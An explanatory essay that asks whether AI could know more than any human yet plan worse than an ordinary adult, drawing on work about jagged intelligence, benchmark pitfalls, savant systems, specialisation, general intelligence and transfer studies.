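# Could AI know more than any human and still fail at planning and everyday tasks?

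## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program that generates text, and now also computer code and actions on a computer, from patterns in very large collections of human writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Their strengths and weaknesses differ from a person's. In the summer of 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A few months later, leading chatbots advised a man to walk to a repair shop 50 metres away when he had to take his car there, as Metz reported in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (2026).

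The hypothetical is the extreme case of that contrast. Developers improve hundreds of separate abilities at different speeds until a system surpasses every human in specialised knowledge, including the best chemist and the best tax lawyer in their own fields, but remains below an ordinary adult in planning and everyday competence. The gap must also result from how the abilities develop, so a system that plans well but whose owner has switched its planning off would not count.

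The idea that an AI could know more than any human is less far-fetched than it sounds. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, start from the observation that a language model's breadth of facts vastly exceeds that of any individual human. The hypothetical requires more than this breadth, because a system can know more in total than anyone alive and still know less about beetles than the leading beetle specialist.

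A system of this shape is lopsided, meaning that it is far above people on some abilities and below an ordinary adult on others. Some authors say "savant". The more common word, "jagged", has a slightly different meaning, which comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026). Ethan Mollick, a management scholar at the Wharton School, and eight co-authors circulated it as a working paper in September 2023, and a journal published it in March 2026. In their experiment, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group did realistic assignments with or without GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. On 18 tasks within the model's reach, consultants who had it completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster. On a managerial problem that the researchers had chosen to lie beyond its reach, consultants with GPT-4 were 19% less likely to get the right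 answer. The "jagged technological frontier" is the line between the tasks within the model's reach and those beyond it, which seemed about equally hard to people.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, used the phrase "jagged intelligence" in a post on 25 July 2024. His example was a model that could not tell whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Mollick pointed him to the paper three minutes later, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it. O'Toole (2026) documented the exchange in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list.

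Jaggedness is unevenness judged against human expectations of difficulty. A jagged system is not necessarily lopsided, because it may not be worse than humans at anything. A model that beat every human at every task, slightly at cooking and by a wide margin at algebra, would still be jagged. Karpathy remarked in *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2025) that people are jagged too, in their own way.

### How a language model gets its abilities

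Training starts with predicting the next word. Developers feed the model a stretch of text with the next word missing, and the model outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary. In an example from The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the text is "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", and the model should give "deserved" a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. A separate program then adjusts the model's weights, the numerical strengths of its internal connections, to make the actual next word more probable. GPT-3, a model from 2020, had about 175 billion weights. Training uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote.

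A model predicts chemistry textbooks better if its weights encode some chemistry, so the adjustments at this stage push the weights toward encoding it, even though nobody sets out to teach chemistry. The model picks up law, Latin and the plots of novels in the same way, which is why its knowledge is so broad. This stage may also explain some of the gaps in that knowledge because, as Metz notes, the internet holds comparatively little about what happens in the physical world.

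Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers. They also pay people to pick the better of several replies, and shift the weights towards the kind people prefer. The stage that matters most here is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a programming task, a program scores the attempt, and training shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. Karpathy attributes most of the capability progress of 2025 to longer runs of this kind. In these runs, models learned to break problems into intermediate steps without humans writing out the right steps for them. He adds that, as a side effect, ability "spikes" around whatever a machine can check.

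Much of ordinary life lies outside that neighbourhood. In an October 2025 talk, transcribed as *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, the policy researcher Helen Toner gave the example of a parent planning a summer of camps for two or three children. The parent has to reconcile friends, reviews and dates. This is not intellectually taxing, but it is hard to see how a program could score an attempt at it. The training method therefore gives one good reason to expect abilities to improve at different speeds, but whether those that improve slowly will stay poor is a separate question.

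People usually use an AI model through a harness, which is software that developers build around the model to supply tools, memory and instructions. Changing the harness can therefore remove a weakness without any retraining, and two test results for the same model can differ because the tests used different harnesses.

### What a benchmark score says

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A score of 85% means that a system, in a particular harness, gave acceptable answers to 85% of the tasks. Prunty and colleagues compare this to saying that a high jumper cleared 85% of her attempts, which is of little use without the height of the bar. Knowing that she can clear two metres is enough to predict that she will fail at three. Most benchmarks report the percentage but not the difficulty of the tasks.

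The percentage can also be misleading in itself. The Yale Review gives several ways this happens:

- Test items, or close relatives of them, may have been in the training text. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems from before 2021, where its training data stopped, and much worse on later ones.
- A correct answer may not survive a small change in the question. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems (five of the kiwis were a bit smaller than average), and every model they tested did substantially worse.
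- The answer may be right for a bad reason. One network that classified skin lesions had latched on to the rulers that doctors tend to lay beside malignant ones.

Karpathy adds that benchmarks are ideal targets for reinforcement learning because they have to be checkable, so laboratories build training tasks close to them and scores rise. All these faults make the system look more capable than it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between test results and performance in real use.

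A person who passes the bar exam almost certainly also knows how to keep an appointment and when to ask a colleague for help, so the exam doesn't test for these skills. An AI model may pass without having them, so the same result supports a much narrower conclusion about what it can do.

### A system as a list of scores

Since a single percentage hides so much, it helps to describe a system by a list of scores, one for each capability dimension, which is an ability on which systems can be ranked. The example here uses invented scores for three abilities, on a scale where 50 is an ordinary adult and 100 is the best human alive.

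| | Recall of chemistry | Route planning | Noticing what a situation requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| System A | 120 | 30 | 40 |
| System B | 70 | 60 | 55 |
| System C | 125 | 45 | 40 |

C is better than A because it is at least as good at everything and better at something. A and B can't be ranked this way, because A knows more chemistry and B does the rest better. Their ranking by average score depends on the weights. With equal weights, A wins by 63.3 to 61.7, but if route planning counts double, B wins by 61.3 to 55. The scores don't determine which weights are right. C also shows that a system can improve on A without getting worse at anything and still be lopsided.

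Much depends on how abilities combine within a task. Suppose a task demands 50 on all three. A's margins over the demand are +70, −20 and −10, and B's are +20, +10 and +5. If strengths make up for weaknesses, the average margin decides, and A comes out slightly ahead (13.3 against 11.7). If the weakest ability limits the whole result, A fails at −20 and B gets through at +5. An ability that limits the result in this way is a bottleneck. Prunty and colleagues put both cases into a single formula. With margins m₁ to m_K for the K abilities that a task needs, the quantity that governs success is, up to a constant,

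z = −(1/τ) · log[(1/K) · Σ exp(−τ·m_k)]

This approaches the plain average as τ approaches zero, and the smallest margin as τ grows without limit. Real tasks lie between these extremes. A system with very uneven margins is worth far more when τ is near zero than when τ is large.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scored two OpenAI models on ten broad abilities, each worth ten points, with a well-educated adult as the standard. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 points in total, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on every ability, so the two can be ranked. Its scores were still very uneven, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero, like GPT-4, for storing new long-term memories. Both models are well behind the best of late 2026. The scale gives no credit for knowledge beyond a well-educated adult's, so it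 can show where a system falls short of that standard but not how far it exceeds it.

### Distinct, uneven, permanent

Discussions of jaggedness tend to confuse three claims. The first is that abilities can be distinguished, so a list of scores is more informative than a single number. The second is that abilities improve at different speeds. The third, and boldest, is that some abilities stay below human level indefinitely.

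None of these follows from the one before. Distinct quantities can rise together, as height and shoe size roughly do in a growing child. Karpathy made a similar point in 2024, when he contrasted language models with the human brain, where knowledge and problem solving "improve linearly all together, from birth to adulthood" (quoted by Metz). Different speeds do not imply a permanent gap either. An ability that starts 20 points below an ordinary adult's and gains four a year catches up in five years, however far ahead the other abilities are by then. The gap lasts only if the gains stop or shrink too fast to close it. Yearly gains of 8, 4, 2 and so on, for example, add up to 16 and never close a gap of 20. Anyone who holds that planning will stay below human level therefore needs a reason to expect such a ceiling, and present-day failures, however silly, do not provide one.

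The strong form of the hypothetical requires a permanent gap between AI's knowledge and its planning. If the two only improve at different speeds, a weak form still holds, in which AI for a time knows more than the best humans but plans worse than an ordinary adult. That period could be short or last decades. Toner expects capabilities to stay uneven, but says this is compatible with AI overtaking people at most or all things in the long run. The economist Alex Imas told Metz in April 2026 that "the valleys in the technology are closing". If he is right, that is evidence against the strong form but leaves the weak one open.

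### Planning and everyday competence

Hendrycks and colleagues define planning as devising a sequence of actions to achieve a specific goal. Three rather different jobs fit that description.

A formal planning problem fully specifies the starting situation, the permitted actions and the goal. The standard example is rearranging a pile of blocks into a given order, one block at a time. A program can check whether a plan works, so reinforcement learning can use the result as a training signal, and conventional planning software can often find a working plan directly.

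Acting in an unfamiliar setting is harder to prepare for because the system has to discover the rules by trying things. ARC-AGI-3, a test that the AI researcher François Chollet released in March 2026, consists of hundreds of game-like puzzles with no instructions. An average untrained person can solve them.

Another kind of planning task is the long-running one, where a system has to pursue a goal over hours, days or thousands of steps. The rules may be familiar and every step easy, but errors accumulate. At 99% reliability per step, the chance of completing a hundred steps without an error is about 37%, so success depends on whether the system notices its errors and recovers. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still listed derailment by simple errors in multi-step projects among the systems' weaknesses. A claim that models can or cannot plan means little unless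 it is about a specific kind of planning task.

Everyday competence means reliably doing what most untrained adults can do, including noticing what a situation obviously requires. Employers take something close to this for granted. Prunty and colleagues point out that when employers hire, they focus on what distinguishes candidates and assume that all of them share the basics.

It differs from commonsense knowledge, which means having the facts. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 full marks for commonsense, on questions such as what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete. The chatbots that recommended walking to the repair shop presumably had the information that a car has to be there to be repaired, but they failed to use it unprompted. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) describes a related lapse, in which a model kept failing at a chess endgame problem and never used the chess software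 it had already loaded to check whether its positions were valid. The word "reliably" matters too. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use if nobody can tell where it will make errors.

How likely a lopsided system is, and how long it would stay lopsided, depends on what determines its scores on different abilities. One view is that intelligence consists of many separate abilities, so excelling at some doesn't imply competence at others. A second is that one general ability drives most progress, so planning and everyday competence should improve along with knowledge. A third is that scores rise together only because developers train for everything at once, and any ability they leave out lags.

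## The view that intelligence is many separate abilities

On the first view, intelligence is a collection of abilities with no common source, so a machine can have a great deal of one and very little of another. A pocket calculator is the simplest example. Defenders of this view also apply it to systems that already do a wide range of things, so they allow that such a system could be the world's best chemist and still be unable to organise a day's errands.

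Those defenders include philosophers, AI researchers and a magazine editor, and none of them sets out the argument for the lopsided system in full. Its strongest version, drawing on all of them, has five premises:

1. Intelligence consists of many abilities, and no single underlying quantity determines how good a system is at all of them.
2. Developers improve these abilities at different speeds, depending on what data they have and what a program can check.
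3. Specialised knowledge is among the fastest to improve, and will pass that of the best human specialists.
4. Planning and everyday competence do not come along with knowledge.
5. Developers will not have raised planning and everyday competence to an ordinary adult's level by other means before knowledge passes the specialists.

If all five premises are true, at some point a system will know more chemistry than the best chemist but plan worse than an ordinary person. The gap would be permanent only if developers never succeeded at the task in the fifth premise.

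The argument depends most on its fourth premise, that planning does not improve along with knowledge. Suppose a system scores 70 for knowledge and 30 for planning, on the earlier scale where 50 is an ordinary adult and 100 is the best human alive. Its knowledge has to rise 30 points to match the best human. If each point of knowledge adds two-thirds of a point to planning, planning will have reached 50 by then, so the system never knows more than any human while planning worse than an ordinary adult. If each point adds only a tenth of a point, planning will have reached only 33. Researchers call this effect transfer, or carry-over, which means that training on one task improves performance on another that wasn't trained. The argument requires carry-over from knowledge to planning to be weak, though not necessarily zero. Developers could also train planning directly, but they wouldn't have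 to if it improved enough with knowledge.

### Whether there is one scale

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, an essay for WIRED, Kevin Kelly (2017) argued against treating intelligence as a single scale, like loudness, with small animals near the bottom, geniuses higher up, and machines rising past both. If such a scale existed, he argued, we should be able to rank eight animals, including a parrot, a cat, an octopus and a squirrel, from least to most intelligent. Nobody has a measure that can do this. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is not very intelligent in most other ways. Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He expected many hundreds of new kinds of artificial mind, each better than people in some ways and none of them general-purpose.

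The animal examples show that there is no single ranking of intelligence. They are weaker evidence about how machine abilities develop, because evolution fitted each species to a different way of life, while the large AI laboratories mostly work towards the same list of tasks.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, give the philosophers' version of this argument. They call the view Kelly criticizes the linear model. To defend it, someone would have to list every type of task, give each a weight, measure a system on all of them and combine the results into a single score, such as 3.56. Someone else could choose equally reasonable weights and get a very different score. In the earlier table, for example, systems A and B switched order when route planning counted double.

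Chilson and Schwitzgebel propose that intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, rather than a position on a single line. The more kinds of goals and environments it covers, the more general it is. People do reasonably well by this standard but are far from universal. They can't, for example, sense electric fields in water or dodge a softball while hovering. The intelligence people consider ordinary is only the kind familiar to them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence", which can be superhuman in one domain and subhuman in another, and can give both brilliant and absurd answers within a single domain.

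Chilson and Schwitzgebel start from the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, Schneider (2026) distinguishes lopsided "savant" systems from artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the strict sense, meaning a machine that nobody could tell from a normal human on ordinary cognitive tasks. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel explain her category, a savant system exceeds that standard in at least one ability and falls below it in others. Chatbots fit this description. Unlike a narrow system such as a chess program, they integrate material from many subjects, but they have struggled with tasks as basic as counting. To make a chatbot pass for a normal adult, developers would have to fix its weaknesses and also make it worse at what it does best. Schneider therefore thinks that people who expect a human-like machine to appear as a warning of superhuman ones may never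 get that warning.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss a drawback of the word "savant". It recalls savant syndrome, a label for people who have a cognitive or developmental disability along with one extraordinary skill, such as naming the weekday of any date over several centuries. Many autistic people object to the term because they have long suffered from the stereotype. The human cases are relevant to the argument because they show that very high ability in one area can coexist with serious difficulty in another, even in a human brain. But such people are rare, so they are weak evidence of what usually happens.

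### The supersized machine

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a spoof paper put online on 31 March 2017, parodied Kelly's claim about meaninglessness less than four weeks before his essay appeared. It gives seven arguments that no machine can ever be larger than a human. One is about the concept of "human-level largeness", which could refer to height, volume or weight. People differ in all of these, and there is no agreed way to combine them, so any future machine will therefore be larger than humans on some measures and smaller on others.

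This reasoning has the same form as Kelly's, and a cargo ship is a counterexample. A ship is taller, bulkier and heavier than any person, so it is bigger no matter how much each of those measures counts. There may be no answer to whether a parrot is smarter than a cat, but a system that matched or beat the best human at every ability would be smarter than humans however those abilities were weighted.

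Daniel Reeves used the parody in *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, an essay written just after the release of xAI's Grok 4 model. He accepts that intelligence has many sides and that current AI is "spiky", far ahead of people at chess and far behind them at being a useful employee. He proposes defining AGI as the point at which nobody can find a way AI is less capable than humans. He expects AI to reach that point, though the exact day may be impossible to name, like the day a growing child becomes smarter than a chimpanzee.

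This refutes the idea that "smarter than humans" has no meaning, but it is a much weaker argument against the possibility of a lopsided system. Reeves assumes that AI will one day have no blatant deficiencies because its overall capability is rising, but overall capability can rise while one ability barely improves. The comparison with size also makes the question look easier than it is, because measures of size are closely linked. If a sculptor doubles the height of a statue and keeps its shape, its volume increases eightfold. The link disappears when the shape can vary freely. A hundred metres of fishing line is longer than any person and lighter than a newborn baby. Whether an AI model's abilities are linked as closely as the statue's height and volume is an empirical question that the parody can't settle. The parody also doesn't refute Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who object to reducing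 all abilities to one number. They accept that a machine with no notable weakness is conceivable, but think it much less likely than a system with gaps.

Reeves concedes that an adult human is not smarter than a chimpanzee in every way, but he thinks this stopped mattering once people could irrigate deserts and drive a car on the moon. That seems right about chimpanzees, but only because people can do without the few things chimpanzees do better. Irrigating a desert takes a lot of planning, so an AI system that was poor at planning would lack one of the abilities that made the human advantage decisive.

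The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, who helped Reeves work out his argument, disagreed with him on one point. He expects AI systems, however skilled, to keep doing some things that look incredibly dumb and are bad for them. They will probably learn to work around their weaknesses, much as people learn to turn on the light before entering a dark room, but a system attempting something really big can't avoid every kind of task it is bad at. This does not reassure Easwaran about the dangers of AI, which he expects to look weirder than in most depictions.

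### Why knowledge might arrive without planning

None of this shows that planning in particular would lag. The best reason to suspect it would comes from Melanie Mitchell, a scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, who argued in The Yale Review in June 2026 that having one skill often predicts having similar skills in people, but not in current AI. A model may answer a question perfectly in one wording and fail when the question is reworded in a way any person would consider equivalent. She quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in autumn 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called the problem fundamental.

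Mitchell's examples mostly concern similar tasks, such as an arithmetic problem with and without an irrelevant remark about small kiwis. This somewhat strengthens her argument, because if ability doesn't reliably carry over between tasks this close, there is less reason to expect it to carry over from chemistry to organising a house move. But these failures show only that a system is unreliable within a skill. It could still match humans at that skill on average, and better training may reduce the failures without changing anything else about the system.

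Mitchell's explanation is that people and other animals seek out information, intervene in the world and care what happens next, whereas a language model starts as a passive predictor of text. Planning is largely about intervening and seeing what happens, so such a model could plausibly fail to learn it. She quotes a 2022 essay in which Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence. They may well be right, but their claim applies less and less to the systems people use, because reinforcement learning adds a stage in which the model acts, if only on mathematics problems and code.

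The many-abilities view doesn't depend on denying that humans have general intelligence, though it may seem to. Psychologists have found for a century that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and the shared part is called g, or general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel draw on the psychologist Howard Gardner, who doubted that humans have such an all-purpose capacity. Steven Pinker, in *Comments on General, Artificial, and Super-Intelligence*, defends g as a measure of how people differ from one another but considers it completely irrelevant to AI. He says g exists because people's scores on tests of vocabulary, memory for digits and factual knowledge are correlated, probably through something like the overall efficiency of the brain. A machine that stores facts in some other way need not show the same pattern, and measurement would be needed to find out whether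 it has one of its own.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, K. Eric Drexler (2019) argues that standard definitions of superintelligence fail to separate learning, the capacity to acquire abilities, from competence, the abilities a system already has. A система can have one with almost none of the other, as a baby does when it learns quickly but can do very little, or a program does when it has many abilities but its weights no longer change. In adult humans the two go together, because people become chemists only by learning chemistry, and someone who has done that can presumably learn to plan a delivery round in an afternoon. A model gets its knowledge of chemistry from training on billions of examples, which ends before anyone asks it a question. We therefore can't infer from that knowledge how quickly the model would learn something else.

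The separation that allows a wide gap to appear could also let developers close it quickly. Drexler points to self-driving cars, which can pool the experience of a whole fleet and share what they learn. Similarly, if a laboratory works out how to train planning, every copy of the next model gets that ability, whereas a person who learns to plan improves only their own planning.

Mitchell's evidence consists largely of mistakes, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against reading too much into mistakes. Their example is image classifiers, which an engineer can cause to mislabel a picture by altering it in ways no human eye would notice. A 2019 experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues suggested that the programs were responding consistently to image features that people can't see, although critics had taken such errors as proof that the programs understand nothing. Humans are fooled by optical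 illusions, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence. A bizarre error on one task shows a gap at that task. Likewise, a high score on an IQ test is weak evidence of how a model would cope with a wide range of real situations. The chatbots that told a man to walk to the repair shop without his car therefore showed a gap in their everyday competence, and only a much broader set of tests could show how large it is.

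### Specialists and generalists

Some defenders of the view also argue that a machine can't be good at everything. Kelly relies on an engineer's rule that nobody can optimise every dimension at once. A Swiss army knife, for example, does many things passably but none very well. He adds that two centuries after the industrial revolution, still no single machine beats an average human at everything that person does.

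Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, turn this into a technical argument. LeCun is one of the four authors. They begin by denying that people are general at all. Magnus Carlsen, by wide agreement the best chess player in history, is bad at chess by the standards of a modern computer, and he only looks good beside other humans. They then give several reasons why specialists should win:

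- The "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result from 1997, implies that no single learning method is best for every possible problem.
- A fixed supply of energy spread over more and more tasks leaves less for each, and in the limit of infinitely many tasks it leaves nothing.
- Training on several tasks at once can make a system worse at some of them, because the tasks compete for the same weights or pull them in opposite directions. Researchers call this negative transfer.
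- Planning is computationally hard. With ten permitted actions at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of twenty steps, and in the worst case no known shortcut avoids a search that grows in this way.

They conclude that one AI should predict the shapes of proteins and a different one should fold laundry. AlphaFold did so well at predicting protein shapes because its makers built it for that one job.

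This argument is fairly convincing about how to build the best protein-folder, but less so about whether a system would be lopsided. It compares a generalist with the best possible specialist, while the hypothetical compares a system with an ordinary adult. A generalist could lose to AlphaFold at proteins and to a purpose-built route planner at routes, and still beat almost every human at both. The "no free lunch" theorem covers all conceivable problems, including ones without any pattern, whereas the problems people care about share many patterns. Laboratories also have only two hundred abilities to cover, rather than infinitely many, and they keep adding computing power to spread across them. Planning is as hard for people as for machines, but ordinary adults get through the day because everyday plans rarely come near the worst case, and a machine could take advantage of that too.

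Negative transfer is the more serious point, but Goldfeder and colleagues themselves say that training on several tasks helps when the tasks share an underlying structure. They also note that some models send each query to a specialised subset of their weights, so a single system can contain several specialists. Learning more chemistry could therefore help, hurt or have no effect on planning, depending on how much the two have in common inside a particular model, and no general theorem settles which.

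They do offer one reason that applies to planning in particular. A language model produces its output piece by piece, and each piece depends on the ones before, so an early error can throw off everything that follows. They argue that errors therefore grow exponentially with the length of the output, which would make long plans likely to fail however much the model knew. The simplest version of this calculation, which gave the 37% chance of completing a hundred steps without an error, assumes that the model never corrects its mistakes.

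Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk rejected this starting point. They argued that the human brain is extremely general because, with enough time, memory and data, it could learn anything that a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. This dispute hardly matters for an AI that knows more than any human but fails at everyday tasks, because planning a trip and noticing that a car repair requires the car are among the problems people can handle, whether or not we call human intelligence general.

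Instead of AGI, Goldfeder and colleagues want Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which they define as a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and at useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns something new. To build it, they recommend world models, internal simulations that let a system try out an action before taking it. So they think current language models are badly suited to planning, but not that machines in general are. Their argument supports a gap between knowledge and planning that lasts as long as the present design does.

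Drexler bases his case for specialisation on economics. AI systems are useful because they provide services, such as translation or engineering design, and he expects these services to expand until they cover nearly everything, including the development of new services. The collection as a whole would then have general intelligence. An agent, a system that chooses its own actions to pursue goals, would be one product among many, and he argues that a single all-purpose agent would offer no compelling advantage over the collection. If he is right, developers could achieve superhuman knowledge in every field without needing one system that plans its own affairs.

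That would make the lopsided system a likely by-product of commerce, at least at the level of components. It lends less support to the idea that AI as a whole will be bad at planning, because Drexler lists planning among the services that AI could provide at a superintelligent level, and other services might supply what one component lacks. Since 2019, it has also turned out that a separate product isn't needed for each service, as the same language model now translates, writes code and answers legal questions. Companies are now selling agents too, often as personal assistants, as Mitchell notes in The Yale Review. This gives them a commercial reason to make models plan, whatever Drexler thought of the value of agents.

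Schneider also looks beyond the single system and reaches a darker conclusion. She told Big Think that superintelligence would emerge from savant-like systems linking together into "megasystems". On her account, even if each model has weaknesses, the network they form may not.

Mitchell also argues that a job is more than a set of independent tasks, because the person doing it has to see how the tasks affect one another and adjust when something changes. This helps explain why separate abilities matter outside a laboratory. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because neural networks would be better at the work within five years. Ten years later there was a shortage of radiologists. Reading scans is only one of the abilities the job requires. But hospitals may have other reasons for keeping radiologists, including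 law and growing demand, so the case is suggestive at most.

### Two hundred abilities

The chance that AI passes human level on every ability depends heavily on whether the abilities move together. Suppose there are 200 abilities and that by some date AI has a 95% chance of passing human level on each. If the abilities are independent, the chance of passing on all of them is 0.95²⁰⁰, or roughly one in 28,000, and on average AI falls short on ten. If the abilities move together perfectly, so that AI passes on all of them or none, the chance is 95%.

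Intermediate cases need an assumption about how the abilities are linked. The simplest is a bell-curve model in which every pair of abilities has the same correlation, which here ranges from 0 (no link) to 1 (perfect agreement).

| Correlation between abilities | Chance that all 200 pass | Chance that knowledge passes and planning doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.004% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 79% | 2% |
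| 1 | 95% | 0% |

The middle column shows why the two sides find each other's expectations so odd. People who think abilities are independent consider a machine without weaknesses practically impossible, while those who think abilities rise together see it as the normal outcome. Even a correlation of 0.5 raises the chance of such a machine several thousandfold, but humans are still more likely than not to keep some advantage.

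The right-hand column gives less support for expecting the lopsided system. If abilities are independent, at least one is nearly certain to lag, but it could be an ability such as judging the ripeness of melons. For any ability named in advance, such as planning, the chance of a shortfall is only the 5% assumed in the example. Expecting poor planning in particular requires believing that the chance of good planning is much lower than 95% and that gains in knowledge do little to raise it. This is the fourth premise again, and the number of separate abilities is not evidence for it.

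Independence also doesn't make the gap permanent. If the chance for each ability later rises to 99.99%, the chance that all 200 pass is 98%, even if they are independent. The gap can be permanent only if the chance for at least one ability stays low however long developers work on it.

A language model's abilities are unlikely to be fully independent. Its chemistry and planning skills share weights, training text and a computing budget, so a laboratory that doubles the budget will probably improve both. But they may not improve equally, and an ability that improves a little with each budget increase can still be the last to reach an ordinary adult's level.

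## The view that one general ability drives most progress

People who think a single general ability drives most AI progress can accept that some skills improve more slowly than others. But they expect whatever makes a system better at chemistry to make it somewhat better at planning too, so no skill should stay still while the rest improve. On this view, an AI that knows more than any human but can't organise a day's errands might exist for a while, until general progress brought its planning up to an ordinary adult's level.

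### Spearman's schoolchildren

The idea of a general ability comes from psychology. Charles Spearman (1904), in *General Intelligence*, compared pupils at a preparatory school on classics, French, English, mathematics, music and the ability to tell two nearly identical tones apart. Every pair correlated positively, so pupils who were good at one tended to be good at the others. Classics correlated 0.83 with French, 0.70 with mathematics and 0.63 with music. Music correlated more strongly with mathematics than with telling tones apart, which was the lowest correlation of any pair at 0.40.

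Spearman suspected that the true links were stronger, because errors of measurement blur them. To correct for this, he divided the observed correlation between two abilities, p and q, by a figure for how well repeated measurements of each agree with one another:

true correlation = r_pq / √(r_pp · r_qq)

He tested the formula on target shooting. A man and a woand each fired several times at the same series of numbered bands. The man's hits correlated 0.52 with the woman's, while his rounds correlated 0.74 with each other and hers 0.36. Dividing 0.52 by √(0.74 × 0.36) gives about 1, which is correct because both had aimed at the same bands. When he applied the formula to ratings of village children's intelligence and tests of their senses, the answer was again about 1. He concluded that dissimilar mental activities correlate only because they all draw on "some common fundamental Function (or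 group of Functions)".

Spearman wanted far more evidence before anyone accepted this as a general principle. Later psychologists confirmed the correlations many times. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the shared part, called g or the general factor, typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores. AI models show a similar pattern. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks.

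### Strength, fitness and intelligence

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, applied this way of thinking to AI in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023). He was answering the charge that predictions of runaway AI progress treat intelligence as a mysterious essence, and he replied that concepts are bundles of useful correlations. "Mike Tyson is stronger than my grandmother" means that he would beat her at lifting weights, boxing, wrestling and many other things. The word "stronger" can cover all of these because the abilities nearly always go together. If arm strength had nothing to do with grip strength, and neither helped in a fight, the word would be useless. It also stops being useful in close cases. Tyson might outbox Arnold Schwarzenegger but lift less, and then the question of which man is stronger would have no answer.

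Physical fitness works the same way. One person sprints faster and another jumps higher, but it still makes sense to call someone fit, because people who run well can usually also swim and climb stairs without trouble. This is partly because every sport relies on the same heart and lungs.

Alexander supports the comparison with two correlations. Scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, the American college admissions test, correlate at 0.72, and the grip strengths of a person's two hands correlate at 0.76. Correlations this strong make it very rare for someone to excel at one thing and be below average at the other, though moderate correlations don't. If scores follow a bell curve and the SAT correlation holds at the extremes, someone who is better at mathematics than all but one in 740 people has only about a one in 1,100 chance of being below average on the verbal part. If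 the correlation were 0.40, like that between music and pitch in Spearman's school, the chance would be nearly one in ten.

Alexander then extends the pattern beyond people. Humans are better than chimpanzees at both halves of the SAT, and GPT-4 is better at both than GPT-3 or GPT-2. This is true, but these comparisons, like the one between Tyson and the grandmother, are between very unequal minds. A system with the best chemist's knowledge and a child's planning is a harder case, and we can't tell from the word "intelligence" whether such a system is likely.

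### Why one network might have one general ability

The view relies on the idea that predicting text pushes a model towards learning skills, just as predicting chemistry textbooks pushes it towards encoding chemistry. Suppose the training text contains the sentence "The 9.40 train takes two hours and ten minutes, so it arrives at 11.50." A model could memorise that sentence, but a model that can add will better predict the endless others like it. People used arithmetic, legal reasoning, tact and foresight to write what is on the internet, so a model that has to continue all of it would benefit from having each of those skills.

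It is well established that training strengthens whatever improves a model's predictions, but it is partly conjecture that this includes the skills of the people who wrote the training text, rather than simpler substitutes. Planning is a doubtful case because people tend to publish their finished plans and leave out the options they rejected. A model could learn from such text what good plans look like without learning how to make one.

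The next step in the argument is that a single network serves every task, so a better way of keeping track of quantities, or of noticing a contradiction, can help with chemistry, tax law and travel plans alike. It may even be hard to make a network that is weak at just one thing. If a program can learn to distinguish any two kinds of object from a thousand photographs of each, it will also learn to recognise cats, and its designers would have to do extra work to make it fail only at cats. This argument assumes that suitable examples are available, and they are much easier to find for cats than for organising a family's summer.

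Researchers can test whether improvements are shared by training a model on one subject and examining it on others. The results are mixed:

- In *When Domains Interact* (2026), reinforcement learning on any one of four subjects raised a small model's accuracy on a mathematics test by about 20 percentage points. Science improved somewhat with training on other subjects, but logic and puzzles barely improved without training of their own.
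- *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports strong carry-over from reinforcement learning across five training sets and two sizes of model.
- In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026), models tuned on code failed at mathematics and models tuned on mathematics failed at code. Some of them had never had the usual broad training on text, however, so they are a poor test of a view that relies on it.
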